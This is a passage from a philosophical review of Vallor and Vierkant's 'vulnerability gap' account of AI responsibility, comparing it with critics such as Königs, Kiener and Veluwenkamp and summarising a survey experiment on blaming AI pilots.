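Königs supports the challenge about when gaps occur with the example of an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle that injures bystanders. She cannot predict or control what it will do, but she makes no effort to reduce the risks. She is obviously to blame, as she would be if she had known about a high risk or intended the harm. A machine's autonomy can therefore excuse only people who took reasonable care. Königs thinks nobody has clearly explained what such people could do that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless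 with an autonomous one.

Vallor and Vierkant can meet this challenge more easily, because their definition of the vulnerability gap already states when it occurs. Their lone medic closely resembles Königs's engineer, who also designs, builds and operates her machine by herself. Königs makes the engineer work alone to avoid the problem of many hands, which he sets aside because it also arises without autonomous systems, whereas Vallor and Vierkant use the medic to show that many hands are the main problem. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) supports them to some extent by arguing that the AI responsibility gap reduces to many hands and collective agency. If that is correct, Königs has set aside most of what needed explaining. On his own definition, though, the vulnerability gap is not a responsibility gap, because the system's autonomy does not cause it.

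One common worry about gaps is that people may have less incentive to be careful if it is unjust to blame them, punish them or make them pay. Königs replies that a gap excuses only people who were careful already, while careless people can still justly face all three. He adds that it might be fair to make people pay for damage even when they are not to blame for it.

This reply does not work against the vulnerability gap, because Königs discusses what people may justly face, while Vallor and Vierkant discuss what they actually face. If a data scientist on the diagnostic team was careless, it would be fair to blame her, but the patient cannot find her and her colleagues may not know whose mistake it was. She therefore has less incentive to be careful next time. To this extent the vulnerability gap meets Königs's challenge.

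He could still say that investigators and insurers can track down careless people without bringing anyone face to face with a patient. Vallor and Vierkant concede that other incentives might work too, so they would have to rely on their further claim that it is valuable for people to address one another directly.

Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it. Königs points out in reply that the three standard principles for fighting justly do not mention responsibility. They require armies to attack only military targets, to keep unintended harm in proportion to the military advantage, and to use the least harmful means available. Whether a weapon complies with them does not depend on whether anyone is responsible for what it does.

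Sparrow argues that killing people without anyone being responsible is disrespectful. Königs thinks that expressing respect matters much less than saving even one life, and that an army could express it in other ways, such as a monument or a minute's silence. He adds that the link between responsibility and respect is a social convention, which people could change if autonomous weapons turned out to behave better than soldiers.

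A similar argument against Vallor and Vierkant would have some force. A patient might well accept having nobody to be angry with if the system were much more likely to save her life. But the conversations Vallor and Vierkant want to protect do more than symbolize respect. A woman who asks why her brother died wants an answer, which a monument cannot give her, and the person who has to answer may act differently afterwards. How much these conversations should count against lives saved depends on how much trust and learning people lose without them. Vallor and Vierkant give examples of such losses but do not measure them.

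Champagne replies to Königs more briefly in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, arguing that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This dispute is mostly about words, because Königs had already noted that if a gap is problematic by definition, his conclusion is simply that there are no responsibility gaps.

Danaher goes further than Königs and argues that some gaps are welcome. He imagines a doctor who can save only one of two patients because she lacks the time and resources to save both. Whichever she chooses, she has to live with failing someone she had a duty to help. Delegating such choices to a machine could spare people some of this burden, but only if nobody has to take it on in the machine's place. Danaher claims only that this is sometimes worthwhile, but his argument is still awkward for Vallor and Vierkant.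 They recognise that shame, guilt and exclusion can seriously injure people, and think responsibility practices protect against such injury by restraining people's use of power. But Danaher's doctor has not misused her power, so restraint would not spare her.

### The misdiagnosis case under each view

Vallor and Vierkant argue directly with Matthias and Tigard, but not with the other critics and theorists compared here. The main text of their paper does not mention Sparrow (2007), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, or Königs, and the reference list in the copy on PubMed Central, a free archive of journal articles, has no entries for them. That copy lacks the paper's footnotes and its reference list skips six numbers, so the paper may still cite them in passing.

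Only Vallor and Vierkant discuss their misdiagnosis case, so the other verdicts in the table are inferences from what each author says elsewhere. The table assumes that everyone took reasonable care.

| View | A remote team runs the system | One medic built and deployed it |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Gap, because nobody could have predicted this error | Gap, for the same reason |
| Sparrow | No gap if the system is merely unreliable, because whoever chose to use it accepted the risk | No gap, for the same reason |
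| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | Probably gaps in culpability and moral accountability | Tracing satisfied if she knows the system's limits, but she may be unable to explain the diagnosis |
| Tigard | No gap, because either someone on the team is responsible or the demand to hold someone responsible is mistaken | No gap, because she can be responsible |
| Königs | Mostly outside his argument, which sets aside many hands | At most a harmless gap, because she was careful |
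| Vallor and Vierkant | Gap, because no identifiable person is exposed to the patient's response | No gap, because she must answer even if she is not to blame |

Königs disagrees with Vallor and Vierkant about the lone medic less than the table suggests. Königs asks whether she is to blame, while they ask whether she owes the patient an answer. A careful medic could owe an answer without being to blame. Matthias is harder to reconcile with them, because he thinks it unfair to hold her responsible for an error she could not have predicted, and he does not distinguish blaming her from asking her to answer.

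## How the paper has been cited, extended and challenged

Most of the work that builds on *Find the Gap* comes from its authors or their colleagues at the University of Edinburgh. There are few signs of wider influence so far, and no published article devoted to criticising the paper has been found. The strongest challenges to it are arguments other philosophers have made about responsibility gaps in general.

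### Work in and around Edinburgh

Vierkant gave a talk in Edinburgh in February 2024 under the title he and Vallor used for their paper four months later. In July he gave a conference talk in Grenoble with a bolder title, *Why the vulnerability gap is the real challenge to responsible AI*.

He returned to the subject in Prague on 11 November 2025, with a seminar and a public lecture. According to CETE-P, the research centre that hosted him, he repeated the argument about vulnerability, but suggested only that a lack of vulnerability "may be" the most significant gap. The seminar also included the argument that people who use an AI system usually have no part in how it develops its behaviour, so they are often in no position to justify what it did or to commit to improving it.

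This problem differs from the one in the misdiagnosis case, where the patient cannot find anyone to ask. Suppose a family doctor relies on a diagnostic system that her practice bought, and it gets a patient's diagnosis wrong. The patient knows her and can be angry with her. She can apologise and stop using the system, but she cannot improve it. Like the airline desk agent, she is exposed but can do little to put things right, so if there is still a gap here, exposure alone cannot close it.

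The most direct extension of the paper is the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *The Vulnerability Gap*, a doctoral project by Harry Weir-McAndrew that Vierkant and Vallor supervise. It began in September 2024 and should end in August 2028. Weir-McAndrew treats the gap as an asymmetry in which AI exposes the people it affects to more harm while its makers and deployers stay out of their reach. On this definition, the gap can widen when a system puts more people at risk, even if its makers are no harder to reach. He calls one effect of the gap "technomoral alienation", in which people become estranged from the human origins of technological harm and social trust breaks down.

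He draws on Max Weber and Hannah Arendt's writings about bureaucracy and plans recommendations for policymakers and industry. These recommendations could supply the remedy that the paper left to future work. He also aims to show that the vulnerability gap is more useful for governing AI than the traditional responsibility gap, so even within this group that claim still needs defending.

Fabio Tollon, a postdoctoral researcher at Edinburgh on a programme that Vallor co-leads, has written a 2026 book chapter with her, "Entangling Ourselves with AI: Affirmative Responsibility and the Cultivation of Responsible Agency". The title suggests that they develop the agency cultivation view, perhaps with more emphasis on people taking responsibility than on victims holding them responsible. The wider project, the University of Edinburgh's *Making Systems Answer*, has also produced two studies by Louise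 Hatherall and Nayha Sethi of how stakeholders, experts and the public see answerability.

### Use by others

Da Silva's *Responsibility Gaps* (2024) and Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), two surveys of the debate, do not cite the paper, probably because of timing. Da Silva submitted his survey about a week before the paper came out, though he revised it later, and Oimann and Tollon's appeared online only three months after it.

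Oimann and Tollon's survey is still useful for placing the paper. They sort authors by whether they believe in responsibility gaps and by what they think makes someone responsible. On a response-independent view, people are responsible because of facts about them, such as how much control they had, and reactions like resentment are at best a guide to those facts. On a response-dependent view, the practice of holding people responsible determines who is responsible. Sparrow and Himmelreich both take the response-independent view, but Sparrow believes in the gap and Himmelreich denies it. Tigard takes the response-dependent view and denies the gap. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who combines the response-dependent view with belief in the gap, and they call the combination "highly improbable".

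Vallor and Vierkant seem to hold this combination of views. They start from Strawson and the practice of holding people responsible, yet insist that there is a gap. They can do so because the gap they describe is a breakdown in the practice itself, which cannot start if nobody is exposed to the victim. Oimann and Tollon might reply that this is a practical challenge for the practice and not a gap in responsibility. Even so, the paper takes a position that their map left empty, which is a good reason to include it in the next survey.

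The only known independent use of the paper is in Giessler's *AI Agents & Autonomous Action* (2026), a set of slides for a course on accountability at Germany's Hasso Plattner Institute. Giessler asks who is responsible when an AI agent acts without a person checking each step. Giessler combines the vulnerability argument with Luciano Floridi's claim that responsibility can spread so thinly among users, operators and developers that it no longer works, and with Mark Coeckelbergh's claim that responsibility emerges from relationships. Giessler credits both Vallor and Vierkant when introducing the vulnerability argument, but the summary slide credits only Vallor and cites an earlier work of hers.

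The paper is also most dated on agents. In 2024, Vallor and Vierkant could assume that AI rarely automates a whole process, so people still did the work on either side of it. Giessler cites a 2025 estimate by the evaluator METR that AI could handle tasks that take human experts about an hour, and that this length was doubling every seven months. On that trend, agents would handle week-long tasks within two to four years, and Giessler warns that human oversight will lag further behind as agents take more steps on their own. When an agent does a whole task, fewer people take part in it, so the problem of many hands may explain less of the responsibility gap and the machine's lack of vulnerability may explain more. It may also become easier to say who should answer, since one person often starts the agent, although many people still build it.

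### Reducing the gap to many hands

In *Uncovering the gap*, Joan Llorca Albareda argues that the responsibility gap reduces to one of two older problems, depending on how one understands the agency of AI. It is the problem of many hands if only individuals can be responsible, and a question about collective agency if collectives can be too. Either way, it is hard to say what about the gap is specific to AI. Vallor and Vierkant partly concede this, because they trace the gap mainly to the problem of many hands and admit that it existed in companies before AI.

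They can still resist the reduction, because the number of people involved and their exposure to the victim can vary independently. Da Silva describes an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit in which a three-member committee at an employee-owned firm decides whether to cut pay to fund safety measures. The cut goes ahead only if a majority votes yes on each of three questions. If each member votes no on a different question, every question passes by two votes to one and the cut goes ahead, although each member alone would have rejected it. The employees may feel wronged and find nobody to blame, even though only three people took part. But they know all three and can confront them at work, so there is no vulnerability gap.

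A vulnerability gap can also arise without many hands, as when an anonymous programmer working alone releases a faulty diagnostic app. This supports Vallor and Vierkant's claim to have found a separate problem, but it also suggests that they overstate the role of many hands in causing it. Anonymity or distance could matter just as much, and simplifying the organisation would not address either.

### Control as the real problem

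Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Vallor and Vierkant. They argue that there are no responsibility gaps and that the real problem is control. In their view, some harms are accidents for which nobody deserves blame. In other cases, they think philosophers have overlooked someone who is indirectly to blame, like a drunk person who can no longer prevent a mishap but could have while sober.

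Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the key concept is a "control gap", a difference between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A self-driving car, for instance, controls where it goes but cannot understand why it should not hit a pedestrian. Because such gaps expose people to unacceptable risks, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think there is a duty to close them. They suggest four ways: turning artificial agents into moral agents, giving humans meaningful control, safety engineering and social control.

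This objection has considerable merit. A patient would presumably care more about getting a correct diagnosis than about an engineer's remorse for a wrong one. Vallor and Vierkant also cannot dismiss control gaps by pointing out that people lack control too, because Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare the control an agent has with the control it should have. A machine may fall much further short of that standard than a doctor does.

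The best reply is that people have to close control gaps, and they need a reason to do so. An engineer who never hears from patients may settle for less testing than one who does. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also aim only to bring risk within acceptable limits, so some patients will still receive a wrong diagnosis and want someone to answer for it. Vulnerability therefore matters both before and after the harm, but this doesn't show that control is a red herring, and Vallor and Vierkant would lose little by dropping that claim. Veluwenkamp has since moved slightly closer to them. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), he recognises that, alongside misaligned control, it is a problem when people can't easily identify who is to blame. A patient who doesn't know whom to ask has much the same difficulty.

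### Too many people who owe an answer

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener thinks that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, by which he means answerability, not blame. Under what he calls strict moral answerability, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did everything they should have.

Kiener's main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to call this bad luck and carry on. Kiener explains why with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason someone fails to satisfy does not disappear, but becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver can no longer avoid hitting the child, so the next best thing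 includes answering to the child's parents by explaining what happened, assuring them that he took care and acknowledging his part in it.

An accident with an autonomous vehicle may involve software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users. Kiener thinks that many of these people can be answerable at once, and that the difficulty is what to do about this in practice. Vallor and Vierkant can reply that if twenty people owe a patient an answer, she may still not get one, because each can leave it to the others. Kiener could accept this, but on his view the patient has a stronger complaint, because the team members who helped cause the misdiagnosis already owe her an answer, whether or not anyone has told them.

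Kiener also justifies answerability differently, and his justification may be stronger. Vallor and Vierkant defend answerability because it makes people more responsible over time, but the lorry driver took every precaution and may have nothing to learn. The philosopher David Shoemaker concludes that such a driver is not answerable. Kiener can say that the driver is answerable, because refusing to answer would be disrespectful to the parents. Vallor and Vierkant could reply that answering for blameless harms maintains trust, or keeps up a habit that matters when people are at fault. Both replies are plausible, but in both the benefit no longer comes from what this driver learns from this accident.

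(Kiener admits that his argument is not a knockdown one, and that most philosophers do not recognise strict answerability as a form of moral responsibility.)

### Whether the practices deserve protection

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, published four months before *Find the Gap*, challenges something the other critics mostly take for granted. She assumes that responsibility gaps arise where AI is used, but denies that they are unique to AI or that AI itself causes them. She also denies that AI makes matters significantly worse, because she thinks the existing system of praise and blame is fundamentally flawed. In her view, participants in the debate about gaps ignore evidence that these practices do harm, and a long tradition of scepticism about whether anyone deserves blame.

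The scepticism is the easier part to answer. It targets "basic desert", the idea that wrongdoers deserve blame simply because they knowingly did wrong, whatever good or harm the blame does. Vallor and Vierkant do not need this idea because they justify holding people responsible by the effects of doing so. Gogoshin herself notes that forward-looking accounts like theirs avoid the sceptics' objection.

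The evidence of harm is more of a problem for Vallor and Vierkant. They judge practices by their effects, so evidence that blame does more harm than good would count against their proposal. They could accept this and favour gentler practices, in which people explain and repair harm without much condemnation. Gogoshin also thinks people can pursue justice in non-punitive ways, so the two sides might agree on much in practice. They would still disagree about whether the victim's anger has to reach the person who answers for the harm. Vallor and Vierkant think it does, but they have not shown that this helps more often than it hurts.

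### Whom people blame

It also matters whether people direct their blame at anyone who could learn from it. Markus Kneer and Markus Christen tested part of this in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024). They investigated whether there is a retribution gap, Danaher's term for a situation in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves it.

They recruited 398 people online and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or were not native speakers. Of these, 103 were in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. Everyone read a version of Sparrow's example, in which General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory and the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. Some read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI system able to make its own decisions.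 Participants then rated on seven-point scales how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were, with separate questions for causal and moral responsibility.

Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether the pilot was human or an AI. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. Still, the AI's average responsibility rating was above the midpoint of the scale overall and in the United States and Germany, and close to the midpoint in Japan. Participants also held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human pilot, by between 0.58 and 0.73 standard deviations. Kneer and Christen say the reverse in one passage about the study's implications, but their results are clear. The average rating for pilot and general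 together did not differ significantly between the two versions, so the blame seems to have moved from the pilot to the general without shrinking much.

Oimann and Tollon think findings like these most threaten response-dependent views. If holding someone responsible is what makes them responsible, and people hold robots responsible, then perhaps robots are. Vallor and Vierkant have a good answer: blaming EMEX2 does not make anyone more responsible. On their view, the blame participants directed at the machine is wasted. But it could be useful to a company that wants its customers to be angry with the software, a kind of scapegoating that Kneer and Christen warn about.

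The extra blame for the general is less helpful to Vallor and Vierkant, because it suggests that using a machine does not by itself shield the person who deployed it. But the scenario names a commander, so it resembles the lone medic more than the remote team. The participants were also onlookers, and they rated responsibility, not anger or whether the general owed anyone an answer. A better test of the vulnerability gap would vary whether victims could identify and reach someone behind the machine, while keeping the machine the same, and then check whether that person became more careful.
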